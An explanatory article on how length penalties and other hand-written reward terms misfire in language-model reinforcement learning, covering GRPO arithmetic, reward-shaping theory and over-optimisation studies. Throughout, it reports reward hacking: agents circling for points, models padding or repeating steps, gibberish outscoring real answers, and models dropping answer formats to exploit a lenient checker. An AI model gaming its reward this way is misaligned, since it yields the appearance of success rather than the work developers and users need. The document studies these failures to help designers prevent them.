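# Hand-written rewards and length penalties in language-model reinforcement learning, and how they misfire

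## Rewards, proxies and group-based reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually train the model in stages. During pre-training it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and during supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

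The developer has to express everything they want from this last stage through that number. The true objective is what the developer wants from the model, such as correct and useful answers at reasonable cost, and nobody can write it as a formula. Developers therefore score something measurable, and many add hand-written terms, such as a bonus for answers in the right format or a length penalty, which is a reward term that falls as the answer gets longer. These terms take little compute and are easy to explain, but they misfire in ways that depend partly on the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

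### The training loop

In each training step, the model samples several rollouts for every prompt in a batch. A rollout is one complete answer together with its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before the final answer. The reward function scores each rollout, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, to get the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the rollout and a negative one lowers it. The larger its magnitude, the more the probabilities change. The update follows the average of A × ∇ log π(y | x), where A is the advantage, π(y | x) is the probability that the model generates rollout y from prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The updated model then samples new rollouts for the next step.

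*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero until the answer ends. That one final number therefore has to serve as the training signal for thousands of tokens. The group-based algorithm that many developers now use gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a correct answer contains three pages of pointless rechecking, the update reinforces the rechecking as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

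*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to more than five million answers. If one answer in a thousand exploited a flaw in the reward, it would happen over five thousand times in such a run, and each time the update could make the exploit more frequent.

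### Reward models and verifiable rewards

The main reward usually comes from a reward model or an automatic check. A reward model is a second network that developers train on human preferences to score answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b equals σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. For a verifiable reward, a program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0.

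Neither a reward model's score nor a checker's result is the true objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model compresses varied, context-dependent judgements into one uncalibrated number, so a model in training can raise its score through any feature that correlated with approval in the data, such as an authoritative tone. A checker leaves less room for this, but it ignores how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

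For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards, because it had observed that neural reward models were susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. For general helpfulness, where no checker exists, it did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, again out of concern about hacking. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another DeepSeek model compared instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset, to limit length-related bias. Without some such balancing, a reward model can learn from its data to favor longer answers, even though nobody wrote a rule that rewards length.

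### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In language-model training, the KL penalty is a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the resulting reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

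where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the size of the charge. An answer that both models find equally probable costs nothing. One that the trained model finds ten times as probable costs 2.3β. The charge matters because a reward model is trustworthy only on text that resembles its training data. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, since without it the model's text becomes less coherent while training pursues the score.

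Training with verifiable rewards often uses a weaker KL penalty, or none. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained against a learned reward model, used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Shen and colleagues describe a later method, DAPO, that drops the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning training should move the model far from where it began. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many adaptations of older code to reasoning tasks also turn the penalty off.

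That reasoning is persuasive when the reward is only a correctness check, which is about as accurate on unfamiliar text as on familiar text. It is less persuasive when the reward also includes a length penalty. A model that stops reasoning and just guesses has moved far from its starting point, and without the KL penalty, only the correctness reward discourages this change.

### Group-relative advantages

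The algorithm still needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, long the standard method, trains an additional network to predict it, typically one about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does away with this network and scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

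Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose the model samples four rollouts and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Code that divides by n − 1 instead of n in the standard deviation gives ±0.87.) If only one of the four is correct, it receives +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update.

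GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term from the advantage, so these figures do not include it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a close relative, uses the mean reward of the other n − 1 rollouts as the baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage is Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (n − 1), which gives +0.67 for correct answers and −0.67 for incorrect ones in the example with two correct answers.

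### Why developers add terms

The calculation so far does not depend on length. Correct answers of 50 and 2,000 tokens both get a reward of 1 and, in the example, an advantage of +1. The discount factor, a built-in part of reinforcement learning, could separate them because it shrinks a reward more the later it arrives. Yang and colleagues observe that nearly all language-model training frameworks set this factor to 1, which turns discounting off.

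The two answers differ in computing cost by a factor of forty. Models trained only on correctness also tend to write longer answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, with no reward for length, while its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the extra text presumably helped. Developers would like to remove the rest, but a 0-or-1 reward doesn't identify it.

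The usual response is reward shaping, which means adding terms to the main reward to steer learning. The general form is

total reward = correctness + weight × hand-written term

In a length penalty the number that multiplies the length, the penalty coefficient, sets its weight against correctness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the typical length-penalised reward as just such a combination with verifiable accuracy. *OrderGrad* (2026), which also calls the weighted sum a common approach, supplies a concrete case: correctness − 0.2 × L / 3,072, where L is the length of the answer in tokens and 3,072 is the maximum. Applied to four hypothetical rollouts, the formula gives these figures:

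| Rollout | Correctness reward | GRPO advantage | Reward with length term | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 0.997 | +1.12 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 0.870 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, 50 tokens | 0 | −1.00 | −0.003 | −0.87 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −1.00 | −0.130 | −1.12 |

The short correct answer is now reinforced most strongly, as intended. The short wrong answer also scores higher than the long wrong one, which the developer may not have intended. A correct-only penalty, which applies only to rollouts with the right answer, removes this second effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) defines such a reward, which reduces to the plain verifiable reward when its coefficient is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small length term, most of all when every rollout in a group is correct.

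Every correct answer in the table still scores higher than every wrong one, and with a coefficient of 0.2 this holds for all lengths up to the maximum. Even so, *OrderGrad* reports that GRPO with this reward performed poorly and ended in collapse, a sharp and lasting fall in accuracy that often comes with very short answers. *OrderGrad* proposes a rival method and uses GRPO as its baseline, so this result does not establish that 0.2 is harmful in general. It does show that training can fail even when the reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

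Hand-written rewards can also target properties other than length. *DeepSeek-R1* added a format reward, with the same weight as accuracy, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. After the first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's own comparison, but the company kept it because people find the result more readable. The trade was sensible because readability was part of the true objective and DeepSeek had measured the loss in performance.

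### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective. Correctness on a set of problems is a proxy, as are the length of an answer, which stands in for the compute used to produce it, and the weighted sum of the two. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank the outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes omitting a requirement from assessing it incorrectly. Hand-written terms tend to replace one of these faults with the other. For example, a reward for correctness alone ignores compute, and adding a length penalty accounts for it but treats a necessary check and an idle repetition as equally wasteful.

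Wang and colleagues treat reward hacking as the inevitable result of compressing rich aims into simple scores and then optimising hard. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* more cautiously notes that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task, and that problems arise only when the score has a gap and the optimiser can exploit it. This second view seems right, and it gives designers something to check, namely whether the score ranks answers correctly across the range that training will reach.

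The assumption to check in a hand-written reward term is nearly always a directional prior, the designer's belief that more (or less) of some quantity is always better. The two plainest cases are "shorter is better" and "longer is better". In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both on Qwen3, a family of open models, using rewards that differed only in the sign of the length term. The short reward was correctness − L / Lmax and the long reward was correctness + L / Lmax, where L is the reasoning length and Lmax its maximum.

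Before any such training, they measured how the models' accuracy varied with answer length. On questions that a model solved more than a quarter but no more than three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its correct answers and was lower for both shorter and longer answers, so neither prior holds across the whole range of lengths. This is a correlation, and some of the long answers may have been long because the model had already gone wrong.

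A prior that holds only up to a point leads to two kinds of failure, over-optimisation and reward hacking. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy still improves the true objective. A length penalty might first remove repetition, which does no harm, then remove steps that the model needs, while the length term keeps improving. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yang and colleagues recall the standard example, a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the player for collecting items as well as for winning. The trained agent circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. Some writers use the term only for cases where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward, which would exclude harmless padding.

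The long reward of He and colleagues led to behavior similar to the boat's. Answers grew longer as intended, but late in training the growth tended to coincide with the model repeating steps it had already taken. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results from adding an unconditional length bonus to a 0-or-1 reward. It addressed this by capping the bonus and giving it only to correct answers.

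The short reward failed in a less expected way. Training the four-billion-parameter model with it at first shortened answers without reducing accuracy. Then the average length began to rise again, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer, even though the reward penalised every token. He and colleagues conjecture that continued pressure towards brevity had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. If they are right, this is neither over-optimisation nor hacking in the usual sense, because the proxy score fell along with performance on the true objective.

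## Why improving a proxy can lower the true objective

Hand-written rewards misfired long before they were used to train language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a reinforcement learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The learner circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on part of each lap and received no penalty on the rest.

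Theorists soon identified a kind of added reward term that cannot cause this failure. A length penalty is not that kind of term, so its designer needs to know how often and how badly a proxy diverges from the true objective.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to the form of the added reward. In the form they recommend, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express any guess about how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

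F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives a small example without discounting (γ = 1). A cyclist pays 1 for every step and collects 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward and a step back earn +2 − 1 = +1, so shuttling back and forth forever beats finishing. If the potential instead rises by 3 from each position to the next, the step back costs 4. The round trip then loses 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

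With no discounting (γ = 1), a learner that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to the end state collects added rewards of Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. The theorem requires the end state to have a potential of zero in this case, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner did in between. A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions, which for a language model is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Potential-based shaping shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other added reward may make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

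A length penalty of c per token does not fit the formula, because its total is −cL for an answer of L tokens, and a potential-based term must have the same total for every answer to the same prompt. Setting the potential to −c times the number of tokens written so far does make each new token add −c. But the end state must have a potential of zero, so the step that ends the answer adds back all the earlier penalties and brings the total to zero, which a real length penalty does not do.

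Adding the refund would make the term safe but useless in GRPO. Every rollout for a prompt would receive the same extra total, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the term would cancel out of the advantages. Potential-based shaping helps learners that store estimates of future reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it produces the same updates as a suitable choice of starting estimates. GRPO stores no such estimates. A length penalty therefore affects GRPO only by changing the objective, so the designer has to justify that change.

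A length penalty does not necessarily do harm at the optimum. With the coefficient of 0.2 in *OrderGrad*'s reward, the best conceivable model would give the shortest correct answer to every prompt, and a reward for correctness alone would also rate that model as perfect. Real models never reach this optimum because they need to reason before they can answer hard questions. In practice, the penalty's effect therefore depends on how the penalised reward ranks the imperfect models produced during training.

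### When a proxy and the true objective can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study exactly these rankings. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of policy π and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

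If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward. Ties do not count as reversals.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 per room. Suppose first that the robot follows fixed plans. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It gives some plans the same score even though their true rewards differ, but it never ranks a plan above one with a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, while the true rewards are 1 and 2.

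The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom at random on one day in ten, averages 1.1 on both rewards. The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although that robot does just over half as much work.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state multiplied by how often the policy does so. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, expected reward changes at a constant rate along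 any straight line. When two rewards increase fastest in different directions, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a region without gaps, so some pair of them lies along that direction. Restricting the set to policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward does not help, because these also fill a region. A finite set of policies does leave gaps, and a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for it.

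A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the theorem does not strictly cover language models, but a reversal is still easy to construct for them. Suppose the developer cares only about accuracy and the reward is correctness − 0.2 × L / 3,072, where L is the answer's length in tokens. A model that is always right in 2,000 tokens earns 0.870 on average, and a model that is right 90% of the time in 50 tokens earns 0.897. The reward ranks the less accurate model higher, even though it places every correct answer above every wrong one. The designer should therefore check not only how the reward orders single answers but also how much average length it treats as equal to one percentage point of accuracy, here about 154 tokens, and decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

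Skalse and colleagues concede that their standard for hackability is arguably too strict. It ignores how likely training is to reach the policies that make a pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training would seldom discover and which does little harm. They stress that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to produce hacking.

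*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition that a developer can test more directly. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, it defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the base policy. For a length penalty, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. This criterion detects a collapse but misses a smaller loss, such as when a run gains five points of accuracy with the penalty but would have gained fifteen without it.

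### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's score on the true objective changes as the model is optimised against a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the true objective. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 series against a proxy and recorded both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

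They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As a measure of how far optimisation had gone, they took d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α / 2β
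- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β the strength of the decline. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives these scores:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
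| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

The initial model scores zero, so by the last row training has made the model worse than it was at the start. The peak is broad in this example, and the model keeps at least 90% of the best gain at any KL divergence between 4 and 16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training.

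Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy would be real, and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Once a reward model has learned to favour longer answers, optimisation lengthens them past the point where extra text helps. A designer who hand-writes a reward that always favours one direction, such as longer answers, makes the same error without any data.

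*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports a run in which the proxy score rose steadily while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. One late answer consisted largely of the words "ensure", "quality" and "integrity" repeated over and over. The proxy model scored it 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave no more protection than stopping training early. Whatever the size of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

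Better proxies did help, as larger reward models had a smaller β and more training data raised the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a theoretical model to limit the benefit of more data. The achievable gain grows at most like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the KL divergence go much beyond log M therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score closely followed √log M, though they selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy. A length penalty is not learned from data, so more data cannot improve it, and a designer can only change its form or weight.

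### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the language model without a reward model. They make it give more probability to preferred answers and less to rejected ones, relative to a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these algorithms on a summarisation task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

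Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. Under loose constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The Gao formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length, since DPO tends to produce ever longer answers. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not remove over-optimisation and may have worsened it, so the models were evidently exploiting other features besides length.

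A verifiable reward has no learned score to exploit, but a term added to it can still dominate. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, added a reward for intermediate steps to GRPO training on mathematics. They cut each answer into six segments, sampled continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer. With a low weight, the added reward made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after an equal number of updates. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 percentage points below that of training on the final answer alone.

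At every checkpoint of the failing run, the step-level part of this term's update pointed almost exactly along a separate estimate of the direction that raises expected accuracy, with a cosine of at least 0.969. Answer lengths stayed within 1% of those in the low-weight runs, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the problem. However, the KL divergence from the initial model was about 30 times as large, and the randomness of the model's output also changed. Singh and colleagues consider these changes consistent with over-optimisation. The term is a difference between two estimated values, much like potential-based shaping, but they rescaled it within each answer and applied it directly to the tokens, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not carry over.

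Their default checker looked for a boxed final answer and, if it found none, accepted the last number in the text. Models trained with it gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without reducing accuracy. Dropping the box did not harm the mathematics, but it would matter to a developer whose software reads the answer from the box.

### More capable learners and sudden failures

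Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether more capable learners exploit a faulty reward more. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. None involved a language model. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and scored them on the true reward.

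In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. One proxy for traffic control rewarded a high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a controlled car onto a motorway with little disturbance. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. Average speed rose because traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

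Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic task, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards, then kept raising the proxy reward while the true reward fell. This happened even with a proxy that Pan and colleagues otherwise list as harmless.

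They sort the faults into three types, two of which apply to length penalties. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance, as a badly chosen penalty coefficient does. An ontological fault measures the wrong thing, such as token count instead of wasted effort. True reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. These counts are far too small to treat as rates, but they suggest that tuning the coefficient may be easier than choosing the right thing to measure.

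A positive correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against hacking. It appeared in most of the cases, including ones where hacking occurred, and remained high even in fully trained networks. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector came close to chance on at least one task.

Later results do not support a general rule that larger models hack more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse of Pan's pattern. Their smallest model over-optimised almost immediately and relied most on length, while their largest was the least affected. A larger network may be better both at finding exploits and at learning what the feedback was meant to convey,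 and which effect is stronger probably depends on the task.

None of this work lets a developer calculate in advance when a particular length penalty will fail. Skalse and colleagues prove that reversals exist but do not show whether training will reach them. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to runs where the gold score had already been measured. Those curves describe learned reward models, so there is no reason to expect the same constants, or even the same shape, for a length penalty. The abrupt drops that Pan and colleagues found also show that a smooth trend in small models can fail to continue in a larger one. Gao and colleagues had to build an artificial gold model, but developers who train on verifiable rewards can measure accuracy on held-out problems throughout the run, separately from the combined reward, and stop when accuracy begins to fall.

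## Bonuses that reward more of something

The best-studied directional prior is that longer answers are better. Researchers had long noticed that models write longer answers after training on human preferences, but had largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They then grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and checked how far the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from better scores at the same length, and the rest came from longer answers. The same-length share was 27% on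 RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

Next they discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

R = 1 − |L / T − 1|

where L is the answer's length and T is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Simulated annotators, which were OpenAI models prompted to act as judges, compared the results with the model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

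| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight samples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. The judges may have favoured long answers, which would explain part of this, but training for length evidently also changed the content of the answers. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight untrained samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

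The KL penalty probably helped. Without it, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive text and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

These results reflect the reward models of 2023 more than the value of long answers. The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

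### When length alone stops working

The length-only reward had a target, so responses longer than the target earned no extra reward. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, removed the target and rewarded the number of words divided by 100. They used a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained for up to 5,000 steps. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the length reward kept rising.

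Kim and Seo point out that the earlier experiments ran for at most 400 steps, so they would have ended before the decline. Another likely reason for the difference is that their reward had no target and kept growing with every additional word.

Their larger aim was to reconstruct the gold model's preferences from human-readable features, which they call reverse reward engineering. They multiplied the length reward by further factors, each blocking an easy way to earn it. The first was the fraction of the answer's three-word sequences that are distinct. A 100-word answer with no repeated sequences scores 1 × 1 = 1. If the answer instead contains four copies of that text, the length factor rises to 4 but the second factor falls to about 0.25, so the product stays at about 1.

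The next factor was relevance, the similarity between question and answer as measured by a retrieval model. The final version also treated two kinds of question differently. Open-ended questions kept the length reward. For questions with a definite answer, the reward dropped length and used similarity to a reference answer instead. On one of the two datasets, the results were as follows:

| Reward | Rank correlation with gold score | Average tokens | Relevant sentences |
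|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 126 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% |
| Length × distinct sequences | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% |
| Length × distinct sequences × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% |
| Final version, split by question type | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% |

The correlation is between the proxy and gold scores across checkpoints, so a value near 1 means the two rose together throughout training. The split by question type had a further benefit on the other dataset, where Kim and Seo also tested the models on unrelated language tasks. Training on length alone cut the score on those tasks from 34.9 to 7.4, while the final version left it unchanged.

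Training directly on the gold model cut that score to 17.3, although it produced the highest win rate in the comparison. The gold model was therefore also a flawed stand-in for the true objective, and matching it closely does not prove that a reward is good. This objection does not undermine the finding that length helped only in combination with other checks, and only on questions that called for a long answer.

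### Learned length bias today

Reward models still learn to favour long answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, even though the training data had no explicit preference for length. The best correction it tested lowered the correlation only to 0.468. *CoLD* (2025) also found length bias in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that reward models can favour, including paragraph breaks, words copied from the question, exclamation marks and bold text.

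Some developers have now overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer almost three times as long. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

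An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when the answers were concise, but usually chose it once it was padded, so it was responding to length. Several newer models more often chose a concise wrong answer over a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can introduce a bias against them. A developer who adds a length penalty to one of these newer models would penalise length twice.

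Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged its internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents padding. They then removed that direction from each answer's activations before computing the score. This worked for length in both directions. It also reduced a bias against admitting uncertainty, which had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

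A deeper objection to all such corrections is that the right length depends on the question. A request for an explanation calls for more text than a request for a date. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that uniform corrections suppress legitimate preferences about length along with the bias. On WebGPT, their uncorrected reward model picked the preferred answer 62.2% of the time. This fell to 59.1% when the data was balanced by length, and to 57.9% with a method that splits the reward into length and quality parts and discards the length part.

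Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps the length part but has the model set its weight according to the prompt. Accuracy was 63.2%, and the scores had almost no overall correlation with length. A language model trained on this reward wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for one trained on the uncorrected reward. GPT-4o preferred the first model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the second's in 28%. The accuracy gain is only one point, so the losses from the uniform corrections are stronger evidence. In preliminary tests, they also found no length hacking with some combinations of model and data.

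A developer can therefore check for the bias before correcting it. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite the answers in a preference pair to be longer or shorter with the same content, then have the reward model compare them again. If its choice flips in more than half of the comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length and use the rewritten pairs to retrain the reward model.

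### A length bonus for wrong answers

In reasoning training a designer may want longer answers for a better reason, namely that hard problems take more steps. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started from a practical problem. Two models that they trained on correctness alone wrote longer and longer answers until these no longer fitted into the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell. Their remedy, the cosine reward, makes short answers best when the model is right and long answers best when it is wrong. For an answer of L tokens the reward is

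r(L) = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / Lmax))

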